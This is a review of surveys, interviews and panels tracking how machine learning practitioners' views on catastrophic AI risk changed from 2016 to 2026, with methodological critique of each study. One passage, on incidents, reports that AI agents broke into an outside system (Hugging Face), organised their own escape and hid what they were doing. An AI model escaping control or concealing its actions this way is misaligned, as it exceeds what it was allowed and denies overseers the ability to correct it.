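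Gates also asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates warns that this figure is too high, because Gates mostly did not ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If everyone who was not asked had said no, the share of all interviewees saying yes would have been 25%.

Accepting an argument seldom made people want to work on the problem. Of the 55 interviewees who discussed doing alignment research, 13 were potentially interested, and almost all of those 13 wanted to learn more first or needed a specific question or an incentive. Gates concluded that researchers respond better to concrete projects close to their own work than to general philosophical ideas. Believing that AGI would arrive was almost a precondition for worrying about it, so someone who thinks current systems are too limited may never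 consider the rest of the argument.

After ChatGPT, the non-profit Arkose held similar conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 machine learning professionals, for 37 minutes on average, about catastrophic risks and how to get involved in safety research. About half gave feedback straight after the first call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement. If it accelerated nobody else's, the share among everyone Arkose spoke to would be about 41%. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, and those who booked a call had presumably already considered safety work, so the result is weak evidence of how sceptics would respond.

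*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes informal conversations. In a later comment, Hobbhahn wrote that people had become much more receptive to the arguments, but by then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and to few academics.

### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns also asked roughly 28 conference authors to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. Their pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), appeared a month after ChatGPT, so most or all of the answers probably predate ChatGPT. Participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

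The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates's own talk and an essay by the language researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. An overview by Paul Christiano ranked sixth. The two least popular were Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by and for machine learning researchers. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and objected to philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

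The ranking is only approximate. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader of the study calculated that a gap of this size would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the texts were equally popular. Everyone also read the texts in the same order, so earlier texts may have affected reactions to later ones. Participants knew who had written each text, and an author's fame may have influenced their ratings as much as the technical arguments did.

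The study also measured approval rather than persuasion, as several people pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. Steinhardt's posts barely discuss alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so researchers may have liked them because they contained little to disagree with. Gates's talk is the best counterexample, because it argues directly for existential risk and still came second, even though Gates is not a machine learning researcher. Much of the talk describes what other researchers think, which may have helped.

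### Field's survey

Field's survey is the best later check on this preference, and it gives much more detail about what practitioners know and believe. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those he contacted were NeurIPS authors, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship. Most of the safety specialists came from the fellowship. He reports that 66% of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in safety.

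Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the most common ones into nine statements to test. The table shows eight of them. The last three columns show average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share agreeing | Academics | Industry | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
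| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
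| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The averages are consistent with groups of only 14 industry staff and seven safety specialists, so one or two different respondents could have changed them noticeably. The survey also predates the advances of 2026, and fewer practitioners may now think AGI is too far away to worry about.

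Respondents tended to hold these views in clusters. Field found that some thought of AI as a controllable tool and others as an agent that people might be unable to control. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. An argument about one of these beliefs may therefore fail because the listener rejects the overall view of AI that it assumes.

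Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research:

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

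In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, though the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Respondents were also unfamiliar with some ordinary technical terms: 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, or had only heard of it. This is the standard principle of choosing the model with the smallest errors on its training data. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Although only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation.

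### Why familiarity may not cause concern

Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from ignorance of the research than from disagreement with it.

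The survey cannot show whether reading the safety literature changes people's minds, because those who already worry about AI have more reason to read it. Suppose that 40 of 100 engineers are worried. Half of them read the literature, as do 10% of the other 60, and nobody's mind is changed. A survey would still find a strong link between familiarity and concern, since 20 of the 26 readers (77%) would be worried, compared with 20 of the 74 non-readers (27%).

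The seven safety specialists explain only part of the link in Field's data. They know the terms from their jobs, and their average score implies that none of them thought people could always turn AI off. But even if all seven were among the roughly 26 respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", removing them would raise the 15% to about 21%, still well below 41%.

Other studies have found similar links. Gates found that interviewees who had already heard of AI safety were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that, in ESPAI data, researchers who had thought extensively about high-level machine intelligence were more sympathetic to alignment research. Neither study assigned people at random to learn about the subject, so the same ambiguity remains.

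Field did assign reading at random, giving each respondent one of four passages and having them rate the nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about dangerous technology: one by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. It served as a control for the effect of reading about AI and answering the same questions twice.

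Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, but concern rose only slightly, and the data could not establish that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin of error for comparing two passages would be nearly half a point on the five-point scale, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Reading one passage for a few minutes is also a poor test of how months of reading might affect concern.

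The complaints resembled those in Gates and Burns's study. One respondent objected to "dramatic narrativization", and others to extrapolating from trends in computing power. Field's survey therefore provides some evidence that practitioners dislike dramatic, speculative writing, but none that the texts they prefer persuade them more. Russell's passage summarises the fears of a well-known computer scientist, so it may be popular more because of its author than its technical content.

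### Frontier company staff and academics

In August and September 2025, interviewers asked 25 leading researchers about AI systems automating AI research. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

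Their most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. People can accept this argument without believing that an AI will want to survive or seize power, which may help explain why it appeals to those who dislike philosophical scenarios.

The interviewers chose participants for prominence and variety, and asked them about automated research at length before asking how worrying it was, so the 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of opinion in the field. When the University College London survey asked an open question without prompting, few respondents named existential risk.

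Most staff at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly and their managers encouraged it. One participant said that academics who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly reports that most academics long dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

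The difference has at least three possible explanations. Company staff have seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and one said that this first-hand experience mattered most. Researchers who already believe in rapid progress may also leave universities for frontier companies, in which case the difference would reflect who works where, not who was persuaded. And companies depend on investors, who reward ambitious claims, while academics gain respect by criticising such claims. Tracking researchers' views before and after they change employers would help distinguish these explanations.

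Participants worried about automated research but were divided over "red lines", fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. Some feared that a precise threshold would miss the real danger, that nobody could verify compliance, or that an early limit would block useful work. Almost all favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies had automated their research, an approach closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047.

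The interviewers also asked what would change participants' minds. Many named achievements they could observe, such as an AI completing much longer programming tasks or training a model without help. Practitioners who answer this way may be hard to persuade with better arguments until they see such results.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him and moderated questions. They surveyed the audience before and after and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

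About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Most were not practitioners. A quarter worked in non-scientific jobs, 15% were retired, and only 9% were faculty or academic researchers. Participants were not asked whether they worked on machine learning. The study is useful here as an example of how to measure a change of mind, because it matched each person's answers from before and after.

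The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad bands and a few people switching bands can move the median by 20 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers' estimates changed most, as shown in the table, which omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

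| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If practitioners react like this audience, the arguments will most affect those who have not heard them before. But the "experts" who lowered their estimates were just two people. Familiarity also did not predict this audience's estimates before the talk, although it did in Field's survey. People who choose to attend a lecture on extinction may be worried regardless of how much they have read.

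The survey had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just heard a speaker who plainly wanted higher answers. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because the talk did not convince them.

A better version would randomly assign half of a group of machine learning engineers to this event and half to a talk on another subject, and survey everyone before and after. If estimates rose by 6 points in the first group and 2 in the second, the event's effect would be 4 points. A third survey some months later would show whether the effect lasted. The organisers would also have to recruit without mentioning the subject, as Gates did, because random assignment does not correct for differences between engineers who sign up for such events and those who don't.

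### The evidence for each argument

Strong evidence that an argument persuades practitioners would be a randomized experiment in which it changed their views and the change lasted. No argument in the table has such evidence. For several, the evidence shows only that practitioners use the argument, and they may have believed it all along.

| Argument | Evidence that it persuaded | Evidence that it failed or repelled | Strength of the evidence |
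|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not do what its designers intend | 55 of 95 interviewees accepted it at some point | 58 rejected it at some point | Weak to moderate: many interviews, but no comparison group |
| Instrumental convergence | 55 of 91 interviewees accepted it at some point | 51 rejected it at some point | Weak to moderate, for the same reason |
| Vivid scenarios of superintelligence | No clear effect in Field's randomised test | Readers complained of drama and speculation | Moderate on dislike; weak on persuasion, because the test was small |
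| AI will automate AI research | 20 of 25 leading researchers called it a top risk; some company staff cited their own work | Academics were more doubtful about rapid acceleration | Weak: hand-picked interviewees and volunteers |
| Present harms matter more than extinction | Many signatories of the pause letter gave present harms as their reason | Some safety advocates replied that both deserve attention | Moderate that practitioners believe it; none that it changed minds |
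| Strict rules would discourage open-weight models | Professors and founders used it against SB 1047 | Other professors accepted the cost and backed the bill | Weak: signatories volunteered, and some had business interests |
| Warnings serve regulatory capture | Signatories and forum users repeated it | Others replied that the largest companies opposed SB 1047 | Very weak: mostly anonymous comments |
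| No company can safely slow down alone | Over 1,300 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* | Geoffrey Irving called it an excuse for racing | Weak to moderate: many named staff, but some employers also backed it |
| Current systems are too limited to be dangerous | 76% of those who answered AAAI's question doubted that scaling alone would produce AGI | AI's results in 2026 undercut much of it | Moderate for opinion before 2026; none for opinion since |

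## Panels that follow the same people, and explanations of the change

A panel surveys the same people each time, so it can separate changes of mind from changes in who is being asked. Suppose a survey finds that 20 of 100 engineers are worried about AI, and a survey of 100 different engineers a year later finds 30. A panel would go back to the original 100. If six of them had become worried and four had stopped worrying, 22 would now be worried, so changes of mind would explain two points of the ten-point rise. The other eight would come from newcomers, departures or chance differences between the samples.

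Panels miss newcomers and lose members who drop out, and answering questions about AI every month may change what those who remain think. Still, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. About once a month, members answer five or six forecasting questions and explain their answers in writing. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

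*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. At most 152 of them, or 45%, are practitioners. The published results weight the four groups equally, so computer scientists and industry staff together count for half. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 1,400 members of the American public.

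The practitioners on the panel are elite. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel has few ordinary product engineers. Many people also declined to join, and only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's lists (3.5%) took part.

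About 28% of those who joined had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those originally invited. Murphy and colleagues counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties, so safety specialists made up at most 28% of respondents. Employees of the developers of the largest models made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for both differences did not meaningfully change the results. But weighting cannot correct the results if, for example, the few of these employees who joined were more worried than colleagues who declined.

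According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP is the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. Two earlier projects matched some respondents to their own answers in ESPAI's 2016 round, but both finished collecting data before ChatGPT was released. LEAP started two and a half years after the release, so no panel recorded how practitioners reacted to it.

### How forecasts moved by spring 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute repeated a question from the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

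The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so newcomers cannot explain any change in the results. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

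About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a point. Chance could easily produce the difference between those last two groups, so the evidence for a general rise comes mainly from small revisions. The institute did not report the change for practitioners alone, but Murphy and colleagues had found only small differences between the four groups of experts in 2025.

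The institute did not give the panellists' reasons for the increase when it announced the result. In the 2025 survey, one expert who thought AI might become a technology of the millennium had cited the rate of progress, the level of investment and the competition for talent. Another panellist felt torn between the view that AI is overhyped and will run out of good training data and the view that people flatter themselves in thinking human intelligence is special.

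The scale measures importance rather than danger, so a panellist who raised her rating may have become more hopeful. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if it progresses slowly.

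The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as an affordable system that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The panel seems more cautious than ESPAI's respondents, who had named 2047 for machines that could also do physical tasks. But the panel first answered this question in 2026, so the 2050 date does not show whether its members had changed their minds.

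### Major risks under slow and rapid progress

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the table gives the median expert's answers. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

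| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050.

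These answers imply that people can become more worried overall without changing their view of how dangerous any particular kind of AI is. In a simplified example, a panellist considers only the two scenarios and accepts the median figures for 2100. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she then sees a run of impressive models and decides that rapid progress is as likely as slow, her estimate rises to 6%.

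The figures are not comparable with ESPAI's 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. Killing a tenth of humanity is a lower threshold than extinction, but AI could permanently disempower people without killing that many.

Panellists also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected this early took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it later thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. A panellist could make either prediction without wanting governments to act.

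### Criticism of the progress scenarios

The institute had already used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in its first survey, and the early version of Murphy and colleagues' paper reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists could not choose near-stagnation, and the scenarios offered may have raised their expectations.

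Bouchard also noticed that the 23% was a predicted share of panellists, not a probability. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. A panellist might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another panellist, certain that progress will not be rapid, could also answer 24% if he expected that share of his colleagues to misjudge it.

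Replying in a personal capacity, Connacher Murphy told Bouchard that asking about the panel's future vote let the institute reward accurate answers. He said that "best matching" covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. But he agreed that the paper's presentation needed changes. By 2 December 2025, less than three weeks after the criticism appeared, the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

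The correction does not affect the importance ratings or the catastrophe estimates, because neither used predicted votes. The complaint about the slow scenario is relevant to the catastrophe estimates, though, because a world in which AI stops improving might be safer than the "slow" one panellists had in mind.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* separately complains that the institute's summary of a later survey made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI's ability to forecast. Good Judgment recruited the panel's superforecasters and has a commercial interest in their reputation, but its advice to read the full results as well as the headline is sensible.

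### What moved, and when

An explanation of why practitioners' views changed has to fit the order in which different views changed. The table combines evidence from ESPAI, the panel and public statements.

| Period | What changed | What changed little |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to summer 2022 | Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 49% to 68% | The expected date of HLMI; the median estimate of an extremely bad outcome |
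| Summer 2022 to October 2023 | The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier; prominent researchers warned about extinction | Support for safety research; estimates of extinction |
| Summer 2025 to spring 2026 | Panellists rated AI's future importance somewhat higher | Most individual ratings |
| Summer and autumn 2026 | Company staff and executives called for ways to slow AI development | Unknown, because no published survey compares the same practitioners before and after |

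No single cause explains all the changes in the table. ChatGPT cannot have caused the rise in support for safety research that came before its release, and the incidents of 2026 happened too late to explain why forecasts moved in 2023.

### Surprise at new capabilities

If surprise changed practitioners' views, their forecasts should have shifted after major advances that few had predicted. The dates forecast in ESPAI shifted after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and there is good evidence that experts had underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

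The panel made similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That meant solving only five of the 15 problems, but the panel also misjudged a much larger achievement. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026.

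Some practitioners say such surprises affected them. Stephanie Chan, who had worked in AI for a decade, wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that progress surprised her every few months, "no matter how often I update my predictions". A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction probably revises too little each time. Surprise could therefore keep changing opinions long after a particular model appears.

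Individual forecasts have moved in both directions. FutureSearch tracked well-known commentators and forecasters, few of them working engineers. Most moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier between 2023 and 2025, then several, including Dario Amodei, moved theirs later during 2025. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. These reversals look more like a response to news about AI's abilities than a steady spread of alarm.

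ESPAI's respondents brought their expected dates forward without raising their estimates of the chance of extinction, so surprise explains the change in dates better than it explains fear. The panellists, however, linked faster progress with greater danger.

### The example of Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both publicly changed their views on AI in 2023. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but when he left Google that May, he said he no longer believed this. Large language models had led him to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a model can share what each one learns.

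Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After using ChatGPT and seeing GPT-4, he thought it could arrive in about five to twenty years. He signed both open letters that spring and wrote that year about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might be harmful.

Estimates of extinction risk had not risen by October 2023, when ESPAI next ran, which suggests that not many practitioners had followed these two. Those who wanted to follow a respected figure could also choose LeCun, who had the same award and dismissed the danger.

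Hinton and Bengio may have had more influence on what others were willing to say than on what they believed. A junior researcher who voiced worries about extinction in 2022 risked sounding like a crank, but by June 2023 she could point to two founders of her field who shared them. This fits the fact that public warnings appeared suddenly while survey answers stayed steady. But their influence is hard to separate from the effect of surprise at new capabilities, since other researchers could use the same models that had changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds.

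Bengio's influence also continued after 2023, when he became chair of a series of international reports on AI safety. A panel representing 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical advice on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). No study has measured whether his work persuaded practitioners. Researchers could find out by asking a panel of practitioners which people or publications had changed their minds.

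### Incidents involving real systems

Incidents should change opinions soon after they happen, and most strongly among people who understand the technical details. More than a thousand company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside systems that year.

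Martin argues that the Hugging Face break-in alarmed leading AI experts because the agents had organised their own escape and hidden what they were doing. Such an incident may have persuaded engineers who were unconvinced by philosophical arguments.

But much of the concern predated OpenAI's disclosure. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 already considered automated AI research a severe risk. The LEAP panel gave its catastrophe estimates six weeks before the disclosure, and in early June Anthropic had called for a way to pause development. The break-in may have done more to prompt people who were already concerned to sign than to create new concern.

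### Newcomers and departures

Newcomers can shift the average opinion in a field even if the people who stayed keep the same views. The panel rules this out as the cause of the small rise in expected importance between 2025 and 2026, but not of earlier changes.

The rise in support for more safety research, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, is the change that newcomers to the field are most likely to explain. If half of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and support among the others had stayed at 49%, then 87% of the newcomers would have had to support more safety research. If three quarters were new, the figure would be about 74%. ESPAI's 2023 results showed a much smaller gap between newer and more experienced researchers on a different question, the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Newcomers probably contributed to the rise, but they are unlikely to explain all of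 it unless most of the field was new.

Turnover among authors cannot easily explain why expected dates shifted by 13 years in 14 months. Turnover could have a larger effect after 2023, when many people joined the field because of ChatGPT, but ESPAI has not published a later round.

Resignations get a lot of attention but have little effect on the average views of a company's staff. If 600 of a company's 3,000 technical staff were worried and 20 of them resigned, the worried share would fall only from 20% to 19.5%. A resignation such as Jacob Coxon's matters more for its effect on the people who hear about it.

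### Jobs, shares and research access

Practitioners have a personal stake in how the public sees AI and how governments regulate it. Company employees own shares, startup founders and professors depend on open-weight models, and nearly everyone in the field needs a job. If these interests determined their views, people in different jobs should give very different answers.

Researchers in industry and academia mostly agree on the size of the danger. ESPAI's median estimate of existential risk was at least 5% in both groups, and differences between LEAP's groups were small. Differences over copyright, where companies have an obvious interest, are also modest. Tech Brew reports that 25% of industry researchers in the University College London survey thought companies should be free to train on any public data, compared with 20% of the British public.

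Interests explain more about disputes over particular laws. Founders and professors who relied on open-weight models had good reason to oppose SB 1047, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction. But interests can explain a change of view only if the interests themselves changed.

Of practitioners' interests, job security has changed most clearly. According to the LEAP survey in late 2025, people with a year's experience or less made up 7% of new hires at the top technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panellists blamed AI, and others blamed the wider economy. AI now threatens skilled work close to practitioners' own, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes mathematicians' fears for their work. Programmers who expect AI to take their jobs may become more willing to slow its development, but no survey has tested whether such fears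 also raise estimates of extinction risk.

A few public estimates don't fit the expectation that owning company shares leads current employees to rate AI risk lower than people who have left. According to the same essay, Geoffrey Irving, who has left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Two estimates are very weak evidence, and these rest on different assumptions.

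The executives' September 2026 calls for a slowdown also went against their short-term interests. AI stocks fell, and Sam Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, according to Martin. Executives may still expect to gain later from rules that suit large companies, but that does not explain why warnings became so much more common that summer in particular.

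### Why timing cannot separate the causes of 2026

An engineer who became more worried between June and October 2026 could have been reacting to any of several events. The break-in and *Pacing the Frontier* came in July, followed in September by OpenAI's mathematical result, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for restraint. Martin adds that Anthropic had just reported that users had tried to get help with research that could aid in building biological weapons.

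The survey that Sandle reported in November found a majority for slowing or stopping frontier development, but it came after all of these events, so it cannot show which of them mattered. In five polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults also thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix. Research access and turnover in the profession cannot explain the public's views, although practitioners may have had different reasons from the public.

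LEAP could help because it asked about benefits and risks just before these events. Its survey on benefits closed on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Asking the catastrophe questions again would show which members had changed their estimates. To separate the causes, the institute could first show a random third of the panel an account of the break-in, another third an account of the mathematical result, and the rest neither. By now most members will have heard of both, so the experiment would measure only the effect of a reminder. To measure the effect of the next major incident, the institute would have to ask within days, before other news arrived.
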